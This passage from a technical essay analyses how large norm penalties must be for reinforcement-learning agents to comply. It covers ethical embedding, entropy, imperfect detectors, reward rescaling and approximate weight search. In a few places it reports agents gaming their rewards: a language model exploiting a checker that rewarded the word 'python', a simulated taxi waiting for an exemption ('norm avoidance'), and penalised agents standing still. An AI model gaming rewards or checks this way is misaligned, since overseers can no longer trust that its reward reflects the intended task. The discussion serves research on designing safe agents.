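2. The agent has finitely many policies to choose from, so some finite weight makes every unethical one score lower than the ethical-optimal one.
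3. The agent adopts a policy that exactly maximises the weighted reward.
4. The norm reward registers a violation whenever one occurs and at no other time.
5. The designer wants the policy with the fewest expected violations.

The agent will behave as the designer wants if all five premises hold and the task's rewards and the environment have not changed since the designer calculated the weight. The existence theorem depends only on premises 1 and 2, but a designer who relies on it to control a trained agent needs all five.

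### One policy that is best for every duty

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require a policy with both the best normative value and the best evaluative value, but Dargasz's bridge may have no such policy. Suppose the robot can reach a drowning person only by crossing the bridge, with a 30 per cent chance of knocking a bystander into the river. Suppose also that a rescue earns 1 point and a collision loses 1, without discounting. Crossing then has a normative value of −0.3 and an evaluative value of 1, while waiting has 0 for both. Neither policy is best in both values, so neither is ethical by that standard.

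Dargasz restates the requirement as maximising the sum of the two values. Some policy always maximises this sum, so the existence proof still holds, but what the robot does in the dilemma now depends on the sizes of the two rewards. With a collision penalty of 1, crossing scores 0.7 and the robot attempts the rescue, but with a penalty of 5, crossing scores −0.5 and the robot lets the person drown. A designer who picks the penalty without considering this dilemma therefore still determines whether the robot attempts the rescue. Raising the ethical weight doesn't change the outcome, because it multiplies both rewards.

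A ranking makes that decision explicit. The robot crosses if rescue ranks above the bystander's safety and waits if the order is reversed. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman prove that every finite environment with discounting has a deterministic policy that is best under such a ranking from every starting state, as an ordinary Markov decision process does.

Neufeld and colleagues tested a conflict of this kind in Pac-Man. One norm forbade eating ghosts, and a higher-ranked norm obliged Pac-Man to eat one before its score reached 100. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly instead of learning a table of values. They report that the agent broke the higher-ranked norm in about 4 per cent of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one required, compared with 3.6 for an agent trained without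 norms.

Finding a ranking that fits every case is harder. A robot that always puts rescue first would accept a near-certain collision with the bystander to improve the drowning person's chances by a tiny amount. Dargasz argues that a risky rescue may well be morally required, but doesn't propose a single order of values for all situations. The agent in the thesis links duties to facts, such as someone being in the water, and applies a priority between two duties only when it can't fulfil both. It learns these priorities from a "moral judge" that corrects its behaviour. This is more flexible than a fixed ranking, but it lacks the simple list of objectives that ethical embedding uses to calculate its weights.

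### Finitely many policies to outbid

Suppose the delivery agent can choose how close to drive to the school yard, and can therefore pick any probability x between 0 and 1 of crossing into it. Let its gain in task reward be √x, so that the first small risks save the most time. With a penalty of 1 and a weight of w, the agent maximises

√x − wx

The slope of this expression is 1/(2√x) − w, which is zero at

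x = 1/(4w²)

For weights below 0.5, the formula gives more than 1, so the agent takes x = 1. A weight of 1 gives x = 0.25, a weight of 10 gives 0.0025, and a weight of 100 gives 0.000025. No finite weight brings x to zero. The gain per expected violation is √x/x = 1/√x, which grows without limit as x shrinks, so there is no largest ratio to use as the threshold.

A flat penalty solved the problem for the driver whose penalty shrank with the excess speed. It doesn't help here, because the agent already incurs the full penalty for every violation, and only the chance of a violation shrinks. Restricting the agent to a finite list of risk levels restores the theorem, but finer steps raise the threshold, as they did with the driver's speed. The threshold is 10 for steps of 0.01 and 100 for steps of 0.0001.

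Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difficulty to continuity, an axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose a fast lawful delivery is better than a slow lawful one, and both are better than a violation. Continuity requires some lottery between the fast delivery and the violation to be exactly as good as the slow delivery. Under a strict ranking no such lottery exists, because any chance of a violation makes the lottery worse than the slow delivery, and without that chance the lottery is just the fast delivery, which is better. A single numerical reward always satisfies continuity, so it cannot reproduce a strict ranking over all possible lotteries. This is compatible with the existence theorem, which covers one finite environment at a time. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simpler reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

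The theorem requires an upper bound on the gain per expected violation. Having finitely many policies guarantees such a bound, but one can also exist with infinitely many. If the gain were 3x instead of √x, any weight above 3 would produce exact compliance, even though x could still take infinitely many values.

Another way is for every unsafe policy to incur some minimum loss. This is why the threshold that Massiani and colleagues derived in *Safe Value Functions* works with infinitely many policies. In their deterministic setting, the agent either fails or doesn't, and an unavoidable failure happens within a fixed time, so discounting can shrink the penalty only so far. Smooth models of motion often break the time condition, because a modelled system just past the point of no return can take arbitrarily long to fail. Massiani and colleagues regard these unlimited delays as an artefact of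 the models that often doesn't match observations of real systems.

Even when there is no ceiling, the designer can make violations as rare as desired. Let M be the most task return that any policy can gain over the best policy with no violations. An optimal policy with N expected violations scores at least as much as that compliant policy, so its total penalty, wN, cannot exceed M. Therefore

N ≤ M/w

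In the √x example, M is 1, so a weight of 1,000 guarantees at most one violation per thousand runs. The agent's actual violation rate at that weight is one in four million. If violations this rare are acceptable, whether the agent can still learn under so large a penalty matters more than the lack of exact compliance.

### An agent that maximises exactly

Many learning algorithms add an entropy bonus to an agent's return, rewarding it for being unpredictable to encourage it to keep exploring. Entropy is highest when the agent spreads its probability evenly over all actions and zero when it always takes the same one. A number called the temperature, α, scales the bonus.

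Take a single choice in which a violation gains g and costs p, and compliance scores 0. If π is the probability of a violation, the agent maximises

π(g − p) + α[−π ln π − (1 − π) ln(1 − π)]

Setting the slope to zero gives the odds of a violation:

π/(1 − π) = exp((g − p)/α)

Every increase of 2.3α in the penalty cuts the odds tenfold, but they never reach zero. If the delivery agent's choice of route counts as one step, g is 11.72, and its chance of driving through the yard is:

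| Penalty | Exact maximiser | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 43% | 49% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.025% | 16% |
| 50 | 0 | below 0.0001% | 0.047% |

A penalty just above the threshold is therefore close to useless for this agent. Even with a penalty of 20 and a temperature of 1, a fleet making 1,000 deliveries a day would send a van through the yard about once every four days.

For tasks with many steps, Massiani and colleagues guarantee only approximate safety. *Viability of Future Actions* proves that for any δ above zero, the agent takes each unsafe action with probability at most δ once the penalty exceeds some finite value. An action is unsafe if it makes failure unavoidable. The limit applies at every step, so the risk accumulates. With δ at 0.001 and one unsafe action available in every state, the chance of taking one within 500 steps could be as high as 39 per cent. The designer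 therefore has to choose δ to suit the length of the run. The penalty must also rise with the temperature, since a high enough temperature overcomes any fixed penalty.

The designer can also remove the randomness after training by having the agent always take its most probable action. This policy is exactly safe once the penalty exceeds some finite value. In the single choice, it complies whenever p is greater than g.

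Training with this randomness may even help the agent after the randomness is removed. Massiani and colleagues trained a simulated pendulum and a simulated one-legged hopping robot at several temperatures, then tested each agent by having it take its most probable actions while they added random disturbances. Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood stronger disturbances because they had learned to avoid states with few safe actions. But at high temperatures, some of the hopping robots learned to stand still.

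An agent may also fail to maximise its reward because it hasn't learned well. In the Pac-Man conflict, Neufeld and colleagues used the same penalties to train a deep Q-network. It broke the higher-ranked norm in 41 per cent of games and won 18 per cent, while the PPO agent won 82 per cent.

A weight well above the threshold gives some protection against such errors. Let w* be the threshold weight, and suppose the agent's policy scores within ε of the best possible. If it commits N more expected violations than the ethical-optimal policy, it gains at most w*N in task return and loses wN in penalties. Its score can be within ε of the best only if

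N ≤ ε/(w − w*)

For the delivery agent, an error of 0.1 points allows up to 0.36 violations per run at a weight of 12, but only 0.01 at a weight of 21.72. However, a larger weight may not lower this limit if it destabilises learning and so increases ε.

### Correctly labelled violations

Neufeld and colleagues assume that a function labels every state correctly, and suggest that the labels could come from object detection, for example. They defend this assumption by arguing that recognising a violation and learning to avoid one are separate problems. Researching them separately is sensible, but a penalty calculated for perfect labels is too small when the labels are imperfect.

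Let m be the share of violations that the software misses, and f the chance that it flags compliant behaviour. A violation then costs (1 − m)p on average and compliance costs fp, so the effective penalty for choosing the violation is

(1 − m − f) × p

Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's index, J. It equals the detection probability when there are no false alarms. False alarms weaken deterrence as much as missed violations do, because an agent that often incurs the penalty while complying has less to lose by breaking the norm. If the software misses 20 per cent of violations and flags 10 per cent of lawful trips, J is 0.7, and the penalty for driving through the yard must exceed 16.7 instead of 11.72. When J is zero, the penalty has no effect, and when J is negative, raising the penalty encourages violations.

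False alarms do more damage if the software checks every move, because the lawful route is longer. Suppose the software catches every entry to the yard but also flags each lawful move with probability 0.1. The road has twelve moves that can set off a false alarm, and the yard route has one. After discounting, each point of penalty lowers the agent's expected return by 0.72 on the road and 1.09 through the yard. The difference is only 0.37, so the penalty now has to exceed 31.5. If the false-alarm rate rises above 16 per cent, no penalty can make the agent prefer the road, because it would lose more to penalties there than through the yard.

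The same factor appears in the training of language models. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write Python programs while corrupting the reward for correct answers. Accuracy improved when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Their theory predicts that, as long as J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change where it ends up. Their model earned reward only for correct programs, so the weakened signal had no other reward to outweigh. A penalty, however, has to outweigh the task reward, which labelling errors leave at full strength, so it still needs to be larger.

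Real checkers can be unreliable. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that supply rewards to language models. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model used as a checker accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.50. A norm detector with the same error rates would need penalties twice as large as a perfect detector would.

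Dividing the penalty by J works only if the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The trained model's accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. The equivalent for a norm is the school yard's unmonitored back gate, where J is zero at best, even if the software does well on average.

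A value of J measured before training may also become outdated. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68 per cent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 per cent of a stronger model's. A designer who adjusts the penalty to account for labelling errors therefore has to keep measuring the error rates as the agent improves.

### Wanting the fewest expected violations

Neufeld and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose highest-priority norm is to avoid collisions. The car never leaves the garage, because every trip carries some risk of a collision. Suppose a trip is worth 10 points and has a collision risk of one in 100,000. The threshold weight is then 10 ÷ 0.00001, or one million. Ethical embedding would find this threshold correctly, and any weight above it would satisfy the guarantee by keeping the car parked.

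Ranking the norm above the task has the same result. Shakerinava and colleagues state the strict version as an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than any safe outcome. They acknowledge that such a ranking suits only objectives that people cannot trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. Neufeld and colleagues point out that it can also make an agent neglect its other norms. For example, if avoiding collisions ranks above helping the injured, the car will stay parked even when someone needs to be taken to hospital.

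Designers have good reason to tolerate small risks. People accept a risk of collision whenever they drive, and a car that refuses to take any has drawbacks that a count of collisions leaves out. A penalty below the threshold lets the designer accept some risks and refuse others. At 100,000 points per collision, the trip carries an expected penalty of 1 point and earns 10, so the car sets off. If overtaking on a bend would save 2 points' worth of time but add a collision risk of one in 1,000, the expected penalty would rise by 100 points, so the car stays in its lane. Because the car now trades collision risk against task reward, the penalty is only as sensible as that reward.

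The Pac-Man experiments give some support for relaxing a strict ranking. Neufeld and colleagues scored policies with weights that were powers of a base, but kept the base small enough for a large improvement on a lower norm to make up for a small loss on a higher one. When they compared this with larger bases, which come closer to a strict ranking, compliance with the higher norm improved only marginally, while violations of the lower norm rose significantly. (All these comparisons use averages, which, as *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* notes, cannot separate an objective for each episode from one for the mean.)

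The garage example uses the norm "avoid collisions", which refers to an outcome that no driver fully controls. A designer who wants to keep the strict priority could instead use norms about conduct, such as "obey the speed limit, keep a safe distance and brake for pedestrians", which a car could comply with on every trip. Careful driving would then involve no violations, so even an enormous weight would not keep the car in the garage. But the designer still has to decide how much risk to accept when writing the rules. A safe distance of two seconds allows more collisions than one of four, and no penalty for breaking the rule will prevent the collisions that happen while the car obeys it.

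## Changing the task's rewards or the environment

Ethical embedding calculates a threshold weight for one set of task rewards in one environment. If the rewards change afterwards, an agent that has stopped learning keeps its old policy. The change matters when the agent is still learning, or when a designer reuses the old weight to train a new agent.

### Multiplying every task reward

The threshold weight is the largest ratio of extra task value to ethical shortfall among the unethical policies. Multiplying every task reward by a positive number k multiplies the numerator by k and leaves the denominator unchanged, so the threshold is also multiplied by k. The ethical-optimal policy stays the same because all task values are multiplied by the same factor. For example, if the delivery company counts its earnings in cents instead of euros, the deliveries are worth the same, but k is 100 and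 the weight needed to keep the agent out of the school yard rises from 11.72 to 1,172.

*Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2018) warned of this sensitivity to the relative scale of the rewards. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues consider it most serious for objectives that an agent must fulfil completely, and give the example of a robot that goes to buy something and should never steal it. Stealing saves the robot the item's price, so a penalty that deters it from stealing cheap goods may not deter it from stealing expensive ones.

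In the Public Civility Game, the weight of 0.71 is only 1.4 per cent above the threshold of 0.7. Multiplying the task rewards by k raises the threshold to 0.7k, so taking the garbage to the bin stops being optimal once k passes 0.71 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.014. The threshold for the prohibition alone rises to 0.24k, so throwing the garbage at R becomes optimal once k passes 0.71 ÷ 0.24, or about 2.96. With the weight held at 0.71, the weighted scores are:

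| k | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.43 | 2.27 | 2.29 | Ethical |
| 1.05 | −2.20 | 2.38 | 2.32 | Regimented |
| 2 | 2.24 | 4.54 | 2.88 | Regimented |
| 3 | 6.91 | 6.81 | 3.47 | Unethical |

Between the two limits, L ignores the bin but never hits R, so there are no recorded violations at k = 2.9 and one in every run at k = 3. Raising only the goal reward, from 20 to 20.4, while leaving the step cost at 1 is enough to cause the first failure, where L skips the bin.

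The ethical policy stays optimal as long as k is below w ÷ 0.7, so a larger weight lets the task rewards grow more before the policy changes. With a weight of 7, they can grow almost tenfold before L neglects the bin, and about 29-fold before it throws the garbage at R. But that weight also makes the penalty for hitting R 70 points, in a game where reaching the goal earns 20.

When k is below 1, the old penalty weight is larger than necessary. In theory the agent still does its task for any k above 0, but at k = 0 every compliant policy scores the same, including doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) reports a controlled comparison in which agents trained with a penalty but no outcome reward had zero task success in every training run.

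### Changes that are not rescaling

A new option adds a policy to the comparison. If a customer inside the school yard offers 30 points for a parcel, and the agent collects the points as it enters, the task reward for going through the yard becomes 48 and the threshold rises from 11.72 to 41.7. A weight of 35, which would cover any rescaling up to about k = 3, is then too small. A new lawful option lowers the threshold. If a customer on the first stretch of road offers 5 points, the task reward for taking the road becomes 11.28 and the threshold falls to 6.72.

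A change in the discount factor can push the threshold either way, depending on what the violation gains:

| Situation | Threshold at γ = 0.9 | Threshold at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery, then the run ends | 11.7 | 1.9 |
| Endless deliveries, a penalty for each trip through the yard | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Endless deliveries, a single penalty for forging a permit | 86 | 837 |

With one delivery, the shortcut only makes the reward arrive sooner, and a patient agent loses little by waiting ten moves. If deliveries never end, the agent can use the time saved to make more of them, which a patient agent values as much as an impatient one does. A forged permit keeps benefiting the agent for as long as the agent takes the future into account. Changing from one delivery to an endless series therefore matters far more at γ = 0.99, where it raises the threshold for the yard almost ninefold.

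In the Public Civility Game, binning the garbage delays a 20-point reward by one move and loses 1 point immediately. With discount factor γ, the net loss from the detour is 21 − 20γ, and dividing by the bin reward of 10 gives a threshold of 2.1 − 2γ. The weight of 0.71 is below this threshold if γ is less than 0.695. The prohibition is safer because its threshold is at most 0.26 for any discount factor.

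Adding a constant to the reward for every step looks harmless, and it is harmless if all runs have the same length. If they don't, a positive constant favours long runs and a negative one favours short runs. Adding c per move is worth 1.9c on the two-move yard route and 7.18c on the twelve-move road, so the delivery agent's threshold becomes

11.72 − 5.28c

Designers often subtract a point per move to discourage delay. In this task, that raises the threshold to 17.0, so an agent with a weight of 12 goes back to driving through the yard. Adding a point per move instead lowers the threshold to 6.4, but if the bonus is above about 2.2 points per move, the agent gets more reward by driving around forever than by delivering anything.

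Step costs can affect how an agent treats norms even when it ranks those norms above its task. Alcaraz trained a simulated taxi with this ranking, under a speed limit that exempted taxis running late in the evening. In one version of the environment, Alcaraz removed the cost of each move before the pick-up and added a reward for picking up the passenger. The taxi then waited for evening so that the exemption would apply and it could drive fast without breaking a norm. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance.

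Compliance can also earn less reward while the violation stays the same. If roadworks close the road, the best compliant option is to stay at the depot for 0 points, and the threshold rises to 18. The choice of weight is more awkward if ice makes the agent slide into the yard at the start of one road trip in ten, which gives the road a norm value of −0.1. At a weight of 12, the road scores 5.08 and the yard scores 6, so the agent drives through the yard every time. It takes the road at weights between 13.0 and 62.8. Above 62.8 it stays at the depot, which is the only policy with no violations. The threshold has therefore risen to 62.8, although most designers would probably prefer a lower weight.

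### One weight for a family of environments

To use one weight in several environments, a designer needs it to exceed every ratio in every one of them. Let i stand for an environment in the family and ρ for any unethical policy in it. The condition is

w > (V₀,ᵢ^ρ − V₀,ᵢ*) / (Eᵢ* − Eᵢ^ρ) for all i and ρ

A single weight works for a whole family of environments exactly when the ratio of task gain to ethical shortfall is bounded across the family. Any weight above the bound works in every environment. If there is no bound, then for any weight, some environment contains an unethical policy with a higher ratio, and that policy beats the ethical-optimal one. A finite family always has a bound if each environment has a threshold, and any weight above the largest threshold works.

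For an infinite family, the ratio cannot exceed M/δ if no violation gains more than M in task value and every unethical policy falls short by at least δ. Limiting the rewards puts a maximum on the gain but does not guarantee a minimum shortfall. The lane beside the school fence gained the delivery agent 1.47 points, and with a one-in-ten chance of crossing into the yard, its ratio was 14.7. In a town where the same lane carries a one-in-a-thousand risk, the ratio is 1,470.

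Even within one environment, the weight needed can depend on where the agent may start. In Dargasz's simulation of the robot on the bridge, the ethical embedding algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when every run began in the same state and 3.56 when Dargasz required ethical behaviour from every state. Changing the map and norms also affects the weight. The travelling merchant's weight for staying out of dangerous areas was 57.5 in one case and 2.9 in another.

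A finite family may not have a common weight if the constraints permit some violations. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) proves that, for two known task rewards under the same safety constraints of this kind, there may be no single penalty function that makes the best constrained policy optimal for both. For example, if the delivery agent may use the yard on up to half its trips, its best policy is to use it on exactly half. A penalty makes that policy optimal only if the agent is indifferent between the two routes, which requires a penalty of exactly 11.72. If the task rewards double, the required penalty rises to 23.4. For a norm that permits no avoidable violations, any penalty above 23.4 works in both cases.

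### Rewards without an upper limit

Alcaraz rejects adding penalties to the task reward, partly because when that reward is unbounded, the agent may find a violation that leads to a reward large enough to outweigh whatever penalty the designer chooses. Alcaraz compares this to Pascal's wager, in which the prospect of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. In the terms used above, M is infinite, and the designer would need an infinite weight.

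The argument is valid, but many tasks have a known maximum reward. Alcaraz's taxi earns 100 points for delivering its passenger, and the environment then resets. Every other reward in the basic version is negative, so no run can earn more than 100. The best run without violations earns 79. Ignoring discounting, a penalty of more than 21 points per violation would have made compliance optimal. A delivery company can likewise work out a maximum from its price list and the length of a shift.

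The reply is weaker for tasks whose rewards the designer doesn't control. If a trading agent's reward is its profit, that reward has no obvious ceiling, and a limit based on past profits could fail in an unusual market. A designer can impose a ceiling by clipping, which replaces every reward above a chosen value with that value. This restores the guarantee, but the agent then gets the same reward for every trade whose profit exceeds the ceiling.

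### Why Neufeld calls the penalty size irrelevant

Neufeld's theorem that the size of the penalty is irrelevant is consistent with all of this, because it ranks policies by the norm reward alone. That ranking determines which policies count as ethical, whatever the task's rewards. An agent that maximises a fixed weighted sum of the task and norm rewards may still choose a policy that isn't ethical. For such agents, Neufeld relies on a separate proposition from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which guarantees only that some suitable weight exists.

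Neufeld tested the penalty of 1 with two kinds of agent in the small Pac-Man game. One maximised a weighted sum. The other first kept the actions with the best norm value and then chose among them by task value. Both learned the same policy, which ate 0.142 ghosts per game, compared with 0.851 for an agent without norms. Only the first agent would need adjusting if ghosts became worth more points, because the second never compares points with violations. A ghost is worth 200 points, so the first agent needs a weight of about 200 to refuse one when eating it has no other consequences. If the bonus rose to 1,000, the weight would have to rise about fivefold.

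### Tests in changed environments

Few researchers have tested a penalty outside the environment they chose it for. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues trained L in the same game they had used to calculate its weight. The most direct evidence comes from penalties that software learned by watching an expert. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of explaining why an expert passes up reward. One learns corrections to the reward, which act as penalties, and the other learns costs that constrain what the agent may do.

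Yue and colleagues illustrate the difference with two paths. The first earns 2 points but passes through an unsafe state, and the second earns 1 point and is safe. The expert takes the safe path. A correction of −1.1 in the unsafe state explains this choice, because it lowers the unsafe path's score to 0.9. In a slightly different environment, the paths earn 2.1 and 0.9 points. With the same correction, the unsafe path scores 1.0, so the agent takes it. A constraint that rules out the unsafe state still works, because no reward can offset it.

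After the correction, an expert's action has a higher value than a forbidden action in the original environment. Their theorem shows that, in general, the penalty fails if moving to the new environment raises the forbidden action's value, relative to the alternatives, by more than this difference. A strict constraint still prevents actions that are forbidden in both environments. A constraint that allows some violations loses this guarantee, but it still holds up better than a penalty when the task reward changes.

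Yue and colleagues then tested both methods in four small grid worlds, where an agent had to reach a target without entering forbidden squares. In the original versions, the target was worth 1 point and the agent moved at random 5 per cent of the time. In the new versions, the target was worth 2, 7, 7 or 15 points, depending on the grid world, and the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time. Agents trained with penalties learned faster in the original versions but learned unsafe policies in the new ones, while the constrained agents' costs fell to zero.

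Given the scaling rule, we would expect this result for any penalty close to its threshold. The experiments don't show how a penalty with a deliberate margin would have performed. They also don't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the randomness, since both changed together. Constraints don't transfer automatically either. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) guarantees safety on unseen tasks only under certain statistical and geometric conditions.

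*NormGym* looks like another test of transfer, because Li and colleagues trained agents in a simulated café and then tested them there and in other layouts, such as shops. They trained two kinds of deep Q-network, one of which processed the map with convolutional layers, as image-recognition systems do. Each agent earned 10 points for each of its two goals and lost 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation. A second set of agents trained without the last two penalties. The table gives task success, which counts one goal out of two as half, and the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached both goals with no violations:

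| Network | Penalties | Task success, café | Finished and clean, café | Task success, new layouts | Finished and clean, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 100.0 | 6.7 | 23.7 | 2.0 |
| Standard | Yes | 10.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Convolutional | No | 98.3 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 4.0 |
| Convolutional | Yes | 16.0 | 12.7 | 11.3 | 2.0 |

The penalties greatly reduced task success in the café. They barely increased the share of clean, finished episodes there and didn't increase it at all in the new layouts. This is only weak evidence about penalty size. The penalty for a single violation equaled the combined reward for both goals, so it was probably large enough to make a lawful route the best one, but the agents had to find that route while the norm was hidden from them. The two penalties also changed together. Agents without either penalty did badly in the new layouts too, so much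 of the failure there was unrelated to norms.

Many of the penalised agents seem to have learned to stay put. In the café they waited on about 55 per cent of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they waited on every step.

Li and colleagues also changed the task reward while keeping both penalties fixed. During training, the agent gained 6 points for each move towards its goal and lost 6 for each move away. Task success in the café rose from 10.7 to 39.0 per cent for the standard network and from 16.0 to 54.7 per cent for the convolutional one. The share of clean, finished episodes hardly changed for the standard network (8.0 to 8.7 per cent) but fell from 12.7 to 7.3 per cent for the convolutional one. Reaching a goal ten moves away now earned 60 extra points, so an agent that hadn't worked out the norm could earn more by breaking it than by waiting. That would explain the fall, but the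 fall was only eight episodes out of 150, and Li and colleagues trained each network only once per norm.

### Normalisation, margins and recomputation

Normalisation divides rewards by some measure of their size, so that a change of units has no effect. It has to apply to the task reward before the designer adds the penalty. Dividing the combined reward shrinks the penalty along with everything else and leaves the agent's choice unchanged. If the delivery company divides its task rewards by the largest one, a delivery is always worth 1, and the threshold is 0.586 whether the original reward was 20 or 2,000. (Li and colleagues did not normalise their rewards.)

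Dividing by the largest possible reward also limits the damage from new options. With task rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, the coarse bound for an immediate penalty is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 on any map. But the designer has to know the largest reward in advance. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards doesn't protect against rare prizes. If one move in 10,000 earns 100 points and the rest earn nothing, the standard deviation is about 1, so the prize is still worth about 100 after normalisation.

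Normalising rewards separately for each type of job can remove differences the designer wanted to keep. If delivering urgent medicine is worth ten times as much as delivering an ordinary parcel, the agent will treat the two alike after normalisation. This is appropriate if the norm has no exceptions, but not if an emergency should outweigh it.

A safety margin works best when the designer derives it from the changes that could occur. Doubling the delivery agent's weight to 23.4 protects against a doubling of rewards, but not against the customer in the yard. Changes to the road alone cannot raise the threshold above 18, the full value of the trip through the yard, unless the road becomes a source of violations. A designer who expects roadworks but no new customers can therefore choose a penalty of 19 and ignore the details of the road. If the reward for a delivery might also double, the penalty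 has to exceed 36. Larger margins protect against more changes, but a large enough penalty starts to interfere with learning.

Recomputing the weight is the most reliable remedy when the designer has an accurate model of the new environment. If the task reward is only rescaled by k, the designer can multiply the old weight by k. Other changes to the task reward usually require a new convex hull, because the old one contains the best policies for the old reward. A designer who expects the balance between deliveries and travel time to change can treat them as separate objectives from the start. The hull then contains the best policies for every balance between them, though each extra objective makes it much slower to compute. Some algorithms instead adjust the penalty during training as violations occur.

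Recomputation also depends on somebody noticing the change. A new price list is easy to spot, but a gradual increase in traffic can raise the threshold without anyone editing the reward function.

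## Finding penalties in environments too large to solve exactly

To calculate an exact weight, a designer needs the convex hull, and the algorithm that finds it must go through every state. The calculation for two conflicting norms on the travelling merchant's small map already used up to 256 gigabytes of memory. The maze in the 2026 Pac-Man experiments of Neufeld and colleagues holds 55 food pellets. Each is either eaten or not, which gives 2⁵⁵ combinations, about 36 quadrillion (though not all of them can occur), before counting the positions of Pac-Man and two ghosts.

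Deep reinforcement learning can handle environments too large to solve exactly because its neural networks estimate the value of an unfamiliar state from similar ones. But deep learning algorithms aren't generally guaranteed to find an optimal policy. The designer can't calculate the threshold weight, or be sure that an agent trained with a weight above it will comply. They therefore have to choose a penalty, train agents with it and see how the agents behave.

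### Approximate ethical embedding

Ethical embedding for several agents was first tested on an apple-gathering game with two agents and a grid of 3 by 4 cells. Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, enlarged the grid to 16 by 32 cells and put five agents on it, each of which sees only the 9 by 9 area around it. The rewards are the same as before. Their method, from 2024, has four steps:

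1. Train all the agents with a weight that is almost certainly large enough. The result is the reference joint policy, the behaviour the designer wants.
2. Train them again with a weight of 0, to see what they do without ethical rewards.
3. For each agent, find the weight at which the two policies score the same. Take the largest of these weights and add a small margin.
4. Train the agents with that weight. If they do as well ethically as the reference policy, stop. Otherwise, return to step 3 with the newly learned policy in place of the one from step 2.

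Step 3 uses the same ratio as the exact method, but with a single rival policy instead of the whole hull. One of the two efficient gatherers had a task return of −164.65 and an ethical return of 15.33 under the reference policy, which used a weight of 10. With a weight of 0, it had −125.33 and −0.28. The two policies score the same at

(164.65 − 125.33) / (15.33 + 0.28) ≈ 2.52

Mayoral Macau and colleagues set the weight to 2.6. All five agents then survived each of 1,000 simulated games, and none took an apple it didn't need. With a weight of 0, at least one agent died in every game.

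The ratio is only a guide, and the real test is the retraining in step 4. The ratio compares an agent's returns when everyone behaves ethically with its returns when nobody does, but an equilibrium depends on what an agent could gain if it alone changed its behaviour.

That retraining also showed that the reference policy was not very good. These are the returns of the two efficient agents, with the scores they would get under a weight of 10:

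| Agent | Weight in training | Task return | Ethical return | Score at weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 3 | 10 | −137.98 | 20.92 | 71.2 |
| Agent 3 | 2.6 | −124.56 | 20.93 | 84.7 |
| Agent 5 | 10 | −164.65 | 15.33 | −11.4 |
| Agent 5 | 2.6 | −138.02 | 15.95 | 21.5 |

Even by the reward with a weight of 10, the agents trained at 2.6 did better than those trained at 10. The same is true of the three inefficient agents. A game can have an equilibrium that is worse for everyone, so this doesn't quite prove that the first group learned badly, but it is what we would expect if the heavy weight had disrupted training. (On a map half the size, the only efficient agent scored higher when trained at 10.)

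*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, presents a later version that gets its reference policy from a deep learning algorithm that ranks the ethical reward above the task reward, instead of using a large weight. The designer then finds the weight by binary search between 0 and 10. The designer first trains the agents with a weight of 5 and checks whether their total ethical return is within 4 points of the reference policy's. If it is, the search continues between 0 and 5, and otherwise between 5 and 10. After six rounds the range is less than 0.2 wide, and its upper end becomes the weight.

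Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tested this on two versions of the large game, each with five agents. Efficient agents picked up an apple in 85 per cent of attempts and inefficient ones in 15 per cent, and each agent needed 40 apples to survive. With two efficient agents, the search produced a weight of 2.5. New agents trained with that weight all survived in 100 per cent of games, compared with 10 per cent for agents without ethical rewards. With four efficient agents, the weight was 1.72, and all agents survived in 98 per cent of games, compared with 66 per cent without ethical rewards. Weights of 5 or more reduced the task return and barely improved the ethical return.

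The new agents used a different learning algorithm from the search, which is some evidence that the weights work with more than one algorithm. But both algorithms are variants of PPO, so the test was fairly easy. The whole procedure took seven training runs per environment, each of roughly 70 to 80 million steps.

Binary search assumes that every penalty weight below a threshold fails and every weight above it works. This is true for a single agent that maximises its reward exactly. With deep learning, a training run can fail by chance even when the weight is large enough. A single such failure moves the search to the upper half of the range, and it never returns to the lower half.

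The 4-point tolerance is also loose for checking a norm. Before discounting, 4 points equal four unjustified withdrawals from the donation box, and one agent's extra donations can offset another's violations in the total. In the game with four efficient agents, the total ethical return nearly matched the reference (29.3 against 29.1), but the inefficient agent's task return fell from −7.9 to −18.1. A designer who cares about a prohibition should count its violations separately, as the 2024 experiments did.

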